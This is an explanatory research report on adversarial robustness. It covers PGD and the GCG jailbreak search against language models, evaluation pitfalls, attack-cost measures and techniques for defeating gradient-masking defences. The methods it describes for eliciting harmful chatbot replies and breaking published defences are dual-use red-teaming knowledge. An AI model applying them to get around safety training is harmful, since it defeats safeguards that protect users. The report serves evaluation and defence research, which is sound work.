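# Whether network architecture changes improve robustness to gradient-based adversarial attacks

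## Gradient-based attacks and network architecture

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a loss function scores the network's error, and the gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives, gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce that error. A gradient-based adversarial attack applies the same calculation to the input. An attacker who has the weights leaves them fixed, takes the derivatives with respect to the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, and uses them to change the input to try to make the network fail.

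Researchers use such attacks largely to measure how easily a model fails. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace inputs designed to evade spam filters back to 2004. Two groups independently discovered the gradient method for neural networks in 2013. Defences against it have a poor record. The taxonomy lists one team that bypassed 10 methods for detecting attacked inputs and another that broke 13 published defences. Many defences change how a model learns or add a check around it. Another approach is to change the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, and test whether the attacks become less effective.

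### What the attacker may do, and how evaluators keep score

An adversarial input is an input, changed within stated limits, that makes a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For images, the limits can be exact. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts $x'$ as an adversarial version of a natural input $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ is a distance measure and $\epsilon$ is a small number. A common choice of $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel, called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a typical $\epsilon$ is 8. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the correct answer.

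An attacker on an image classifier has to keep the altered image close to the original, but researchers almost always let an attacker on a chatbot write any text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this difference to what counts as a failure. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". A chatbot that gives dangerous help has failed whatever the prompt was.

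These choices are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what it knows and what resources it may use. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one nobody can disprove a claim of robustness. Researchers usually assume the attacker has the most knowledge possible. In this setting, called a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box access is popular because it permits the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate measurement. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows how the system works.

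An attack budget is the steps, queries or compute an attack may use. (Papers also call $\epsilon$ a "perturbation budget", but it limits changes to the input, not effort.) When text attackers may write anything, the budget is nearly the only thing that keeps a comparison fair. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, therefore records for every attack how many times the model runs, how long the attack takes, and how many arithmetic operations it needs. It also separates the work of finding a prompt from the work of sampling replies to it, since some attacks put almost all their effort into the first and others into the second.

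For classifiers, the score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack as well as the model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on attacked images labeled with their correct classes. It classified 87.3% of unattacked images correctly. With the same weights and the same perturbation limit, $\epsilon = 8$, its accuracy was 56.1% under an attack of one gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Each of these robust accuracies is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

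For language models, evaluators mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted output. A person or, more often, another model judges whether a reply counts as unwanted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate depends on that judge and on how successes are counted. Some studies draw one reply per prompt, while others draw many and count the prompt as successful if any reply is unwanted. A prompt that works on 5% of independent tries will work at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time, so the two methods can give very different rates for the same model. Small technical details also matter. AdversariaLLM corrected how earlier tools split text into tokens, which raised success rates by up to 28% on some models with the same weights, prompts and attack algorithm.

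### PGD: small steps on an image

The standard gradient attack on image models is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues both tested and trained against. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the attacked version after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel value. The function sgn replaces each entry with its sign (+1, −1 or 0), and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the limit back to its edge.

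The CIFAR-10 experiment uses a step size of 2 and limits each pixel's change to 8. Suppose one pixel was 120 in the original image and is 127 after a few steps, and the derivative of the loss there is +0.003. The sign is positive, so the pixel goes up by 2 to 129, and the projection brings it back to the limit of 120 + 8 = 128. Suppose another pixel started at 100, is now 101, and has a derivative of −0.00004. It goes down by 2 to 99, which is within its limits, so the projection leaves it there. Both pixels moved by 2 before the projection, although the second pixel's derivative was 75 times smaller in magnitude.

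Support for using PGD as a test comes from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the loss at those places was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. This inference is sensible, but it is based on image networks from 2017 and does not guarantee that a network with a different structure will be as easy to search.

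### GCG: ranking and then trying token swaps

The PGD update fails on text because it relies on small changes to the input. A pixel can go from 127 to 128, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them.

The loss still has a gradient with respect to the input tokens. Each token is represented as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the loss with respect to each entry estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token were there instead. This estimate is linear, so it is reliable for tiny changes, but swapping a token is a big change. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to narrow down the candidate tokens but too rough to identify the best one.

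*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. The evaluator adds a run of changeable tokens to a request and sets a target, a short opening in which the model agrees to the request. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with the target. In each round, the algorithm uses the gradient to rank all possible replacements at each changeable position and keeps the $k$ most promising at each. It then draws a random batch of swaps from these shortlists, runs the model forward on each altered prompt to get its true loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The next round starts from the new prompt.

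The gradient reduces the number of token swaps an attack has to test. In an invented but realistic example, an attack can change 20 positions and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which gives 640,000 possible single swaps, far too many to try in every round. Keeping only the 256 tokens with the best gradient scores at each position leaves 5,120 swaps, and testing a random 512 of those takes 512 forward passes per round.

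How a search picks its candidates can greatly change an attack's success rate. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on the open model Vicuna, counting how often each made the model reproduce a target string exactly. Two of the earlier methods never succeeded. AutoPrompt, which also ranks candidates by gradient and checks them with forward passes but picks one position to change before each round's search, succeeded 25% of the time. GCG, which considers all positions, succeeded 88% of the time. Tests using only the two methods that failed would have made Vicuna seem very hard to break.

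Rando and colleagues describe discrete searches like GCG as highly inefficient and close to random, and note that people writing prompts by hand still find worse failures than the algorithms do. A failed GCG run is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed PGD run on an ordinary image classifier. Evaluators can also run PGD on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This avoids the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens, but it produces inputs that nobody could type.

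### Neither attack uses the size of the gradient

The overall scale of the gradient does not affect PGD with the sign step or GCG, which matters when assessing changes to architecture. If a change to a network made every input derivative a thousand times smaller, PGD would take exactly the same steps, because the signs would be the same. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign step partly because it makes the step size easier to set. An attack that added the raw gradient times a fixed step size would behave differently. In the example above, it would move the first pixel by 0.006 of a grey level.

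GCG uses gradients only to rank candidate tokens separately at each position. Multiplying all the derivatives at a position by the same positive number therefore does not change the ranking, even if that number differs between positions. GCG then makes its final choice using forward passes, without gradients.

Smaller gradients alone cannot explain why an attack that uses only gradient signs or the ranking of candidate tokens fails on a new architecture. For the attack to fail, the signs or the ranking must change, or the gradients must be so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

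### What counts as architecture

A network's architecture is the structure of its computation, as opposed to the values learned in training. It includes the types of layer, how the layers connect, how many there are (depth) and how large each one is (width). It also includes routing, meaning which parts of the network process a given input, and the decoding scheme, such as whether a language model writes its reply one token at a time or fills in many positions together. It does not include the training data, the training objective, or filters outside the model that inspect prompts or replies.

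It is important to distinguish the effects of architecture from those of training, because training alone can greatly change accuracy under attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) used the same six-layer image network throughout and changed only the training method, from ordinary supervised learning to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from about 5% to 56%. On two harder datasets the gains were smaller, from 3% to 13% and from 6% to 18%. If the architecture had changed at the same time, these gains could easily have been credited to it.

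The residual connection is the connection pattern that comes up most often. In a residual network, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. *TBP-mHC* (2026) writes this as $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l, W_l)$, where $F_l$ is the layer's calculation and $W_l$ its weights. The running vector $x_l$ is called the residual stream. This design makes very deep networks trainable, and a toy case shows why. If each layer's own derivative is 0.1, the gradient through ten plain layers is $0.1^{10}$, or one ten-billionth. With the added $x$, each layer contributes $1 + 0.1$, so the gradient through ten layers is about 2.6. An attacker's gradient travels back to the input along the same path. Hyper-connections alter this path. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes them as expanding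 it into several parallel streams that interact.

### When the same attack does worse

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic. Across thousands of experiments, shallower networks, fewer input features and a simple activation function called ReLU each reduced the damage from gradient-based attacks, and the gains added up. A network with one hidden layer and about 30 features withstood the attacks better than deep networks with adversarial training. The paper concludes, "The architecture itself is the defense." That may be right for this case, since fewer features leave an attacker fewer numbers to change. But better results against certain attacks don't by themselves show that the network is inherently robust, so that conclusion needs a separate argument.

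Carlini and colleagues give the main reason for caution. Researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings on existing models, so those settings may work badly or not at all on a new kind of model, even if it has just as many adversarial inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which the evaluator redesigns for the model or defence under test after asking why the standard version might fail on it. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, AutoAttack, a stronger test that adapts its loss as it runs, could still find adversarial directions where the gradients were unreliable.

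A transfer attack is another way to check whether a model's gradients are a reliable guide for attacking it. It finds adversarial inputs on one model and tries them on another, so it does not need the second model's gradients. It is normally weaker than an attack that uses them. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained without adversarial training. If a transfer attack lowered accuracy more than an attack using the model's own gradients, those gradients would be an unreliable guide.

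Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same kind of goals, the same standard of success and the same conditions for the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues stated this condition for attacks made through a prompt, without access to weights, but it applies equally to gradient-based attacks. Suppose an evaluation meets this condition, and PGD or GCG, with its usual settings, succeeds half as often on the new network as on the old one. What can we conclude about the new architecture?

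## Whether adversarial inputs exist and whether an attack can find them

If PGD or GCG succeeds half as often on the new network, the network may have fewer adversarial inputs, the attack may find fewer of the ones that exist, or both. We can't tell which from the attack success rate alone, because it measures only how often the attack finds an adversarial input.

### Definitions

For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ that it correctly labels $y$, the adversarial inputs within the limit $\epsilon$ form a set:

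$$E_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : D(x, x') \leq \epsilon,\ f(x') \neq y\}$$

The distance from $x$ to the nearest adversarial input, with no limit on how far away it may be, is

$$d(x) = \inf\{D(x, x') : f(x') \neq y\}$$

where inf means the smallest value, or the value that the distances approach. If $d(x)$ is greater than $\epsilon$, the set $E_\epsilon(x)$ is empty. Genuine robustness means a smaller set or a larger distance, and neither depends on any attack.

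Reachability does depend on the attack. For an attack $a$ with a budget $B$, it is the probability of success:

$$R(a, B, x) = \Pr[\,a \text{ finds a member of } E_\epsilon(x) \text{ within budget } B\,]$$

Reachability is a probability because the attack makes random choices, such as its starting point. If no adversarial inputs exist, reachability is zero for every attack, but a particular attack can also have zero reachability when adversarial inputs do exist.

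The same definitions work for a language model if we replace "gives the wrong label" with "gives an unwanted reply" and apply the limit to, say, the number of tokens the attacker may write. With 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts, so nobody can settle the question by trying them all.

True robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any possible attack could produce, so the PGD figures for the CIFAR-10 network were only upper bounds. Programs called verifiers supply a lower bound by proving that particular inputs have no adversarial inputs within the allowed perturbation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both bounds for its networks, using accuracy under AutoAttack as the upper bound and the share of inputs with a proof as the lower. The accuracy under AutoAttack can never be below that share.

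*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the average difference between the loss on the worst allowed input and the loss on the input that the attack finds. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial inputs that the attack misses.

### Three small networks

Suppose the input is a single number, $x = 0$, and $\epsilon = 1.5$, so the attacker may use any value from −1.5 to 1.5. Each network computes a score and makes an error if the score is too high. The attack takes steps of 0.25 times the gradient to raise the score.

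Network A uses $x$ as the score and makes an error when $x$ is above 1. The gradient is 1 everywhere. Four steps bring the input to 1.0, which does not yet cause an error, and the fifth brings it to 1.25, which is adversarial.

Network B first rounds $x$ to the nearest even number, with 1 going down to 0, and makes an error when the result is above 1. Inputs between −1 and 1 become 0, and inputs from just above 1 up to 3 become 2, so B makes the same decision as A on every input. But B's score changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so the attack never leaves $x = 0$. Random guessing works much better, because a number drawn uniformly from the allowed range is above 1 with probability 0.5/3, or 1/6. The probability that at least one of 20 independent guesses succeeds is $1 - (5/6)^{20}$, or about 97%.

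Network C has the same score as A but makes an error only above 2. Gradient steps move the input to 1.5, where the limit stops it. No other search would do better, because no input within the limit causes an error.

| Network | Adversarial inputs within 1.5 | Distance to the nearest | Five gradient steps | 20 random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 1, up to 1.5 | 1 | Succeed | Succeed 97% of the time |
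| B | Above 1, up to 1.5 | 1 | Fail | Succeed 97% of the time |
| C | None | 2 | Fail | Fail |

The gradient attack gives the same result for B and C, although B is exactly as vulnerable as A and C is not vulnerable at all within the limit. A would also have looked safe if the attack had been limited to four steps. PGD's random starting point would help with B, but only because each restart would be one random guess.

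A network can also become less robust while the attack does worse. If the staircase jumped at 0.5 instead of 1, the range of adversarial inputs would be twice as wide as A's, and the gradient steps would still fail.

Random guessing is a good check here only because a sixth of the allowed range is adversarial. If a network took ten numbers and made an error only when all ten were above 1, a guess would succeed about once in 60 million tries. More generally, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that any attack that tests a fixed number of candidates fails on some vulnerable models with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only under an extra assumption, such as that any adversarial inputs fill at least a known share of the allowed region. If that share were known to be a sixth or more, 20 failed guesses would be strong evidence,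 because 20 guesses would all miss on a vulnerable model less than 3% of the time.

Most gradients are less helpful than A's but more helpful than B's. Huang (2026) analyses these intermediate cases in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*. An attack moves in a direction determined by its own loss, which may differ from the direction of the shortest route to an error. Huang's theorem guarantees progress per unit of movement in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The guaranteed progress is half its maximum at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. An attack with poorly aligned gradients can therefore use up its steps or its perturbation limit before it reaches a nearby adversarial input.

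### How much attacks miss on real networks

For small networks, researchers can determine exactly which inputs are vulnerable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) rewrites the network as linear constraints, plus yes-or-no variables for the units that could be either on or off. For each input, a solver given enough time then either finds an adversarial version or proves that none exists.

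One set of results compares PGD with this exact method on four networks that read handwritten digits. The networks had the same architecture, but the researchers trained them to withstand different perturbation limits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, PGD produced an error rate of 4.11%, and the exact rate was 4.38%. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the rates were 39.22% and 48.98%. These rates include images that the networks misread without any attack. Once those are removed, PGD found about 89% of the vulnerable images on the first network and only 57% on the last. Comparing these networks by PGD alone would therefore understate the last network's vulnerability far more than the first's.

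Most of the images PGD missed had their nearest adversarial version only just inside the limit, where fewer random starting points lead to an error. The paper points out that someone could therefore train a network to have its adversarial inputs just inside the limit, and it would look robust to PGD without being so. More steps and restarts do not always help. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an image of an eight that survived 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts, although an exact solver found a version within the same limit that the network classified as a two.

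Despite these failures, gradient search is not generally poor on image models. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input on a small digit classifier, and a strong iterative attack came within 12% of it. An attack this close can still give the wrong result when $\epsilon$ is slightly larger than the true distance. If the nearest adversarial input is at 0.100 and the attack finds one at 0.112, a test at $\epsilon = 0.105$ will wrongly count the image as safe.

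Exact methods cannot handle larger networks, but a stronger attack can show that a weaker one missed adversarial inputs. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a gradient-free search. Accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, which cleans an image before classifying it, and from 75% to 0% for another defence, which removes noise from the image. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed at about 47%. The search therefore found many adversarial inputs that weaker attacks had missed in the first two models, but few in the third.

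The problem is worse for text. Existing attacks mostly failed to make chatbots produce toxic text, and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examined whether this was because the models were robust or the attacks were weak. The researchers built test cases for the older language model GPT-2 in which a solution was certain to exist. They ran through up to a million short token sequences, noted a rare output that one of them caused, and then tested whether each attack could produce the same output. Brute force solves every case by construction. Two gradient-guided attacks, ARCA and GBDA, solved 11.1% and 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Both attacks are older and weaker than GCG, so these rates do not carry over to current attacks, but the same method can be used to test them.

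### From "attack success fell" to "the model is more robust"

The inference is easier to examine with the attack success rate written as a product:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{share of inputs with an adversarial version} \times \text{share of those that the attack finds}$$

Suppose 80% of inputs are vulnerable on the old network and the attack finds adversarial examples for 90% of them, for a success rate of 72%. On the new network the success rate is 36%. This could be a real gain, with only 40% of inputs vulnerable and the attack still succeeding on 90% of them. But the rate would also be 36% if 80% of inputs were still vulnerable and the attack succeeded on 45% of them, or if every input were now vulnerable and the attack succeeded on 36%.

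We can conclude that the new network is more robust only if we assume that the attack searches both networks about equally well. This assumption failed for the digit classifiers above, even though they had the same architecture. It is more doubtful for a new architecture, because researchers developed the attack and its settings on older designs. Researchers can test the assumption, for instance by comparing gradient attacks with searches that use no gradients.

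One must also assume that the chosen attack represents all the others. Robustness is a minimum over attacks, and a network that does better against one may do worse against another. Adding attacks to the test suite helps, but the suite is always a sample of an unlimited set of possible attacks, and the proposition about searches that miss everything also applies to the whole suite.

The conclusion also applies only within the limits and budget of the test. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reports that older text attacks caused toxic output on Vicuna at most 8% of the time. Running PGD on the image input of models that accept both images and text, including one built on Vicuna, succeeded every time. A low success rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the same language model in another. The result does not prove that the text attacks missed prompts that would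 have worked, because an image gives the attacker a different and much larger set of inputs.

If these assumptions fail, the evidence shows only that this attack, with this budget, did worse on the new network. That result may still be useful.

### Why a harder search could be worth having

Attackers have limited time and money. In cryptography, a cipher's strength is its work factor, the computation needed to break it, and an attacker who could try every key would break most ciphers in use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the robustness of language models should be measured the same way, and that defenders should try to make attacks require enough computation to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

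In principle, a classifier can have adversarial inputs that no realistic attack can find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves this by constructing a learning task in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match, so an attacker who alters the input needs a new signature. One exists and is short enough to fit within the allowed change. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possible signature, but an attacker with realistic resources could not unless the signature scheme were broken.

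Adversarial inputs therefore exist for this classifier, but efficient attacks cannot find them. Garg and colleagues left open whether the same is possible for practical tasks such as image classification. They also proved a converse. Under mild conditions, any classifier with a substantial gap between what computationally limited and unlimited attackers can do yields computational problems that are hard on average. Claiming that no efficient attack can find an architecture's adversarial inputs thus means claiming computational hardness, as cryptographers do, and the failure of PGD or GCG is weak evidence for that.

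A more modest, measurable claim is that the new design makes known attacks need a larger budget. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget per request by the attack success rate to get the expected budget per success. An attack that uses 10 units per request and succeeds half the time needs 20 units per success. If a defence raises use to 15 units per request and cuts the success rate to 10%, the attack needs 150 units per success, 7.5 times as many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead proposes predicting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. This number can differ greatly between two attacks with similar success on the first attempt.

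### Measuring the cost of an attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured an attack's computation in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a count that does not depend on the hardware. They included the attack's runs of the model, the gradient calculations, and the computation used by any helper model and by the model that judged the replies. For each number of attack steps up to ten, they plotted the average computation per request against the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. Their main summary measure is the computation at which this share first reaches 50%.

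The study compared GCG with a template attack, which puts the request into ready-made framings, and with PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. One experiment tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, at four stages of training: the base model, fine-tuning on example replies (SFT), training on preferences between replies (DPO), and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check (RLVR). The table gives results on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, with computation in trillions of operations.

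| Training stage | GCG: cost to reach 50% | GCG: success after 10 steps | Templates: cost to reach 50% | Templates: success after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| SFT | Never reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| DPO | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| RLVR | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |

The SFT model looks safest under GCG, which never succeeded on as many as half the requests. The template attack succeeded on half, with less effort than GCG needed to break the base model. Working prompts therefore existed for at least half the requests, but ten steps of GCG did not find them. The model from the final stage, RLVR, took almost as much effort to break with GCG as the DPO model, but far less with templates.

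In another comparison, the ranking of two models depended on the attack. GCG never reached 50% on Qwen3-4B, but it reached 50% after 189 trillion operations on a version with additional safety training. Templates and PAIR both needed more computation on the safety-trained version than on the original.

Operation counts can mislead when architectures differ. In the same study, the number of operations needed to reach 50% with GCG rose 20-fold between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model. Much of that increase may come from size alone, since the largest model has about 15 times as many weights and each run of it takes correspondingly more arithmetic. A design that does more computation per token would likewise look harder to attack even if the search took exactly as many steps. Evaluators comparing architectures should report steps as well as operations.

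The attacks also took little compute in absolute terms. A GCG run over all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. GCG ran for only ten steps, which is very few for this attack, and the researchers did not adapt any attack to the model under test.

### Why measured costs tend to fall

The measured effort needed to attack a model comes from the most efficient attack tried so far, so it is an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs. Better attacks lower it without any change to the model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote search algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones at the same computing budget, and some of them also worked on models not used to develop them. An architecture whose only advantage is that existing algorithms search it badly could lose that advantage as algorithms improve, but better algorithms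 can't reduce the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

Attackers can also spread the computation over many uses. A prompt that took 500 trillion operations to find averages half a trillion per use after a thousand uses, and people can publish it. The search can also run on a different model from the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG prompts on one model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate levelled off early and never came near 50%, so transfer was no substitute for a direct attack here. But it took almost no computation on the target model and did not need that model's gradients.

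Finally, an average across categories of harm can hide the easiest one to attack, which is the one an attacker would choose. For the safety-trained Qwen3 model, the effort needed to reach a 50% success rate with templates varied about fivefold between categories. Making adversarial inputs hard to find is useful to the extent that even the easiest attack on the weakest category takes a lot of effort, and continues to as attacks improve. There is a reason to expect this of the signature construction, but a network whose gradients are merely awkward for an attacker to use would still need one.

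### Harmful replies that a model could have given

A recent measure for language models uses the word "reachability" for something else. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, hold the prompt fixed and look at the replies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and a single refusal reveals only one of them. Their "harmful reachability" is the total probability of all continuations, up to a set length, that a judge would call harmful:

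$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y_{1:L}\ \text{harmful}} p(y_{1:L} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:L}$ is a continuation of $L$ tokens, and $p$ is the model's probability for that continuation. There are too many continuations to sum over, so the researchers follow only the most probable next tokens at each step. In their search experiments, they kept at most two tokens per step and searched eight tokens deep.

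Four open models refused all 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most probable next token, so the attack success rate was 0% for each model. But the probability of a harmful reply was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Sampling many replies per prompt would probably have revealed this difference.

In this report, reachability concerns the search for an adversarial input. Kapoor and colleagues' measure of reachability concerns the spread of a model's outputs for an input the evaluator already has. A model may give almost no probability to harmful replies on every prompt tested and still have an adversarial prompt that GCG fails to find. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by also tracking the highest probability of a harmful reply over all the prompts an attacker has tried so far. Under 18 jailbreak templates, this maximum rose from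 0.004 to about 0.91 for both Qwen models, but only from 0.002 to 0.144 for Llama.

The calculation uses the model's output probabilities and no gradients, so an architecture change that only made the gradients less useful to an attack would not change the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output. However, a gradient attack might find fewer prompts for which that probability is high.

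## How a network design can hide its gradients

The rounding in network B is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients fail to point to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied masking that results directly from how a defence is built. They sorted it into three forms by cause and found a way to get around each.

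### Missing, random and runaway gradients

Shattered gradients are gradients that do not exist or are wrong. They come from operations whose output jumps, such as rounding or a discontinuous activation function (the simple non-linear function that a network applies to a layer's output), and sometimes from numerical instability. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero except where a digit flips, and there it is undefined.

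To get around this, the evaluator replaces the jumping operation with a smooth one in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the output, still runs the real network. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. For network B, the obvious substitute for rounding is a function that returns its input unchanged, so its derivative is 1. Steps of 0.25 then take the input from 0 to 1.25, B rounds this to 2, and the attack succeeds on its fifth step, as it does on network A. The errors the attack finds are real because the forward pass is unchanged. Using the substitute in both passes worked much worse or not at all.

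Stochastic gradients arise when a network makes random choices each time it runs. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, sets a random selection of each layer's outputs to zero. A gradient from a single run then describes only that run's random choices. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over several runs:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Here $g_i$ is the input gradient from run $i$, and $n$ is the number of runs. With enough runs, $\bar{g}$ comes close to the gradient of the network's average output. The original tests of stochastic activation pruning used an attack with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged gradients over ten runs at every step reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

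Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computation, often a loop that feeds each output back in as the next input. The derivative of the whole computation is the product of the derivatives of its steps, so it can shrink towards zero or grow too large to use. Some defences create such a loop by running a generative model many times to move an image closer to the training data before classifying it. Reparameterisation lets an evaluator avoid differentiating through the loop. If the loop computes a function $g$, the evaluator writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The loop leaves such images unchanged, so the attack can search over $z$ and take gradients through $h$ instead.

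### What happened to the defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Six of those seven fell completely and one fell partly. For four of them, the original and re-evaluated accuracies were:

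| Defence | Source of the masking | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | On/off codes for pixels | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar changes to the input | Non-differentiable and random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | Random steps | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long iterated computation | 46% | 9% |

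The rows use different datasets and limits, so the defences cannot be ranked. The remedies did not always match the causes one to one. For example, a smooth substitute in the backward pass was enough against PixelDefend.

The attacks only partly broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to reconstruct the input image. Searching over the generator's input $z$ finds images that would fool the classifier if the reconstruction were perfect, but the actual reconstruction is imperfect and alters those images too. A second attack succeeded on 45% of inputs, leaving 55% accuracy.

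The two defences that did not rely on masking used ordinary architectures and trained on adversarial images. One was the network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy under attack was again about 47%.

Gradient masking can also undermine adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack, but an attack adapted to the encoding reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. In the original tests, adversarial inputs transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, cut it only to 80%, a sign of masking.

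### Large gradients that disagree

Gradients can also exist everywhere and be large but point in inconsistent directions. Athalye and colleagues briefly mention something like this when discussing shattered gradients. It is worth treating as a fourth case because a check for missing, random or tiny gradients would not detect it.

Suppose someone adds a small, rapid oscillation to the score of network A, so that it becomes $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$. This changes the score by at most 0.1, but the derivative becomes $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign on about 47% of inputs. An attack that follows the sign of the gradient now picks the right direction only slightly more than half the time. The network is no more robust, because the distance to the nearest adversarial input has fallen slightly, from 1 to about 0.95.

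Averaging the derivative also works here, because over any window 0.25 wide the average lies between 0.2 and 1.8 and so always has the right sign. The network is not random, though, so the evaluator averages over neighbouring inputs.

In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) attacked diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply together. The models' gradients were as large as or larger than those of conventional models, but the loss oscillated erratically.

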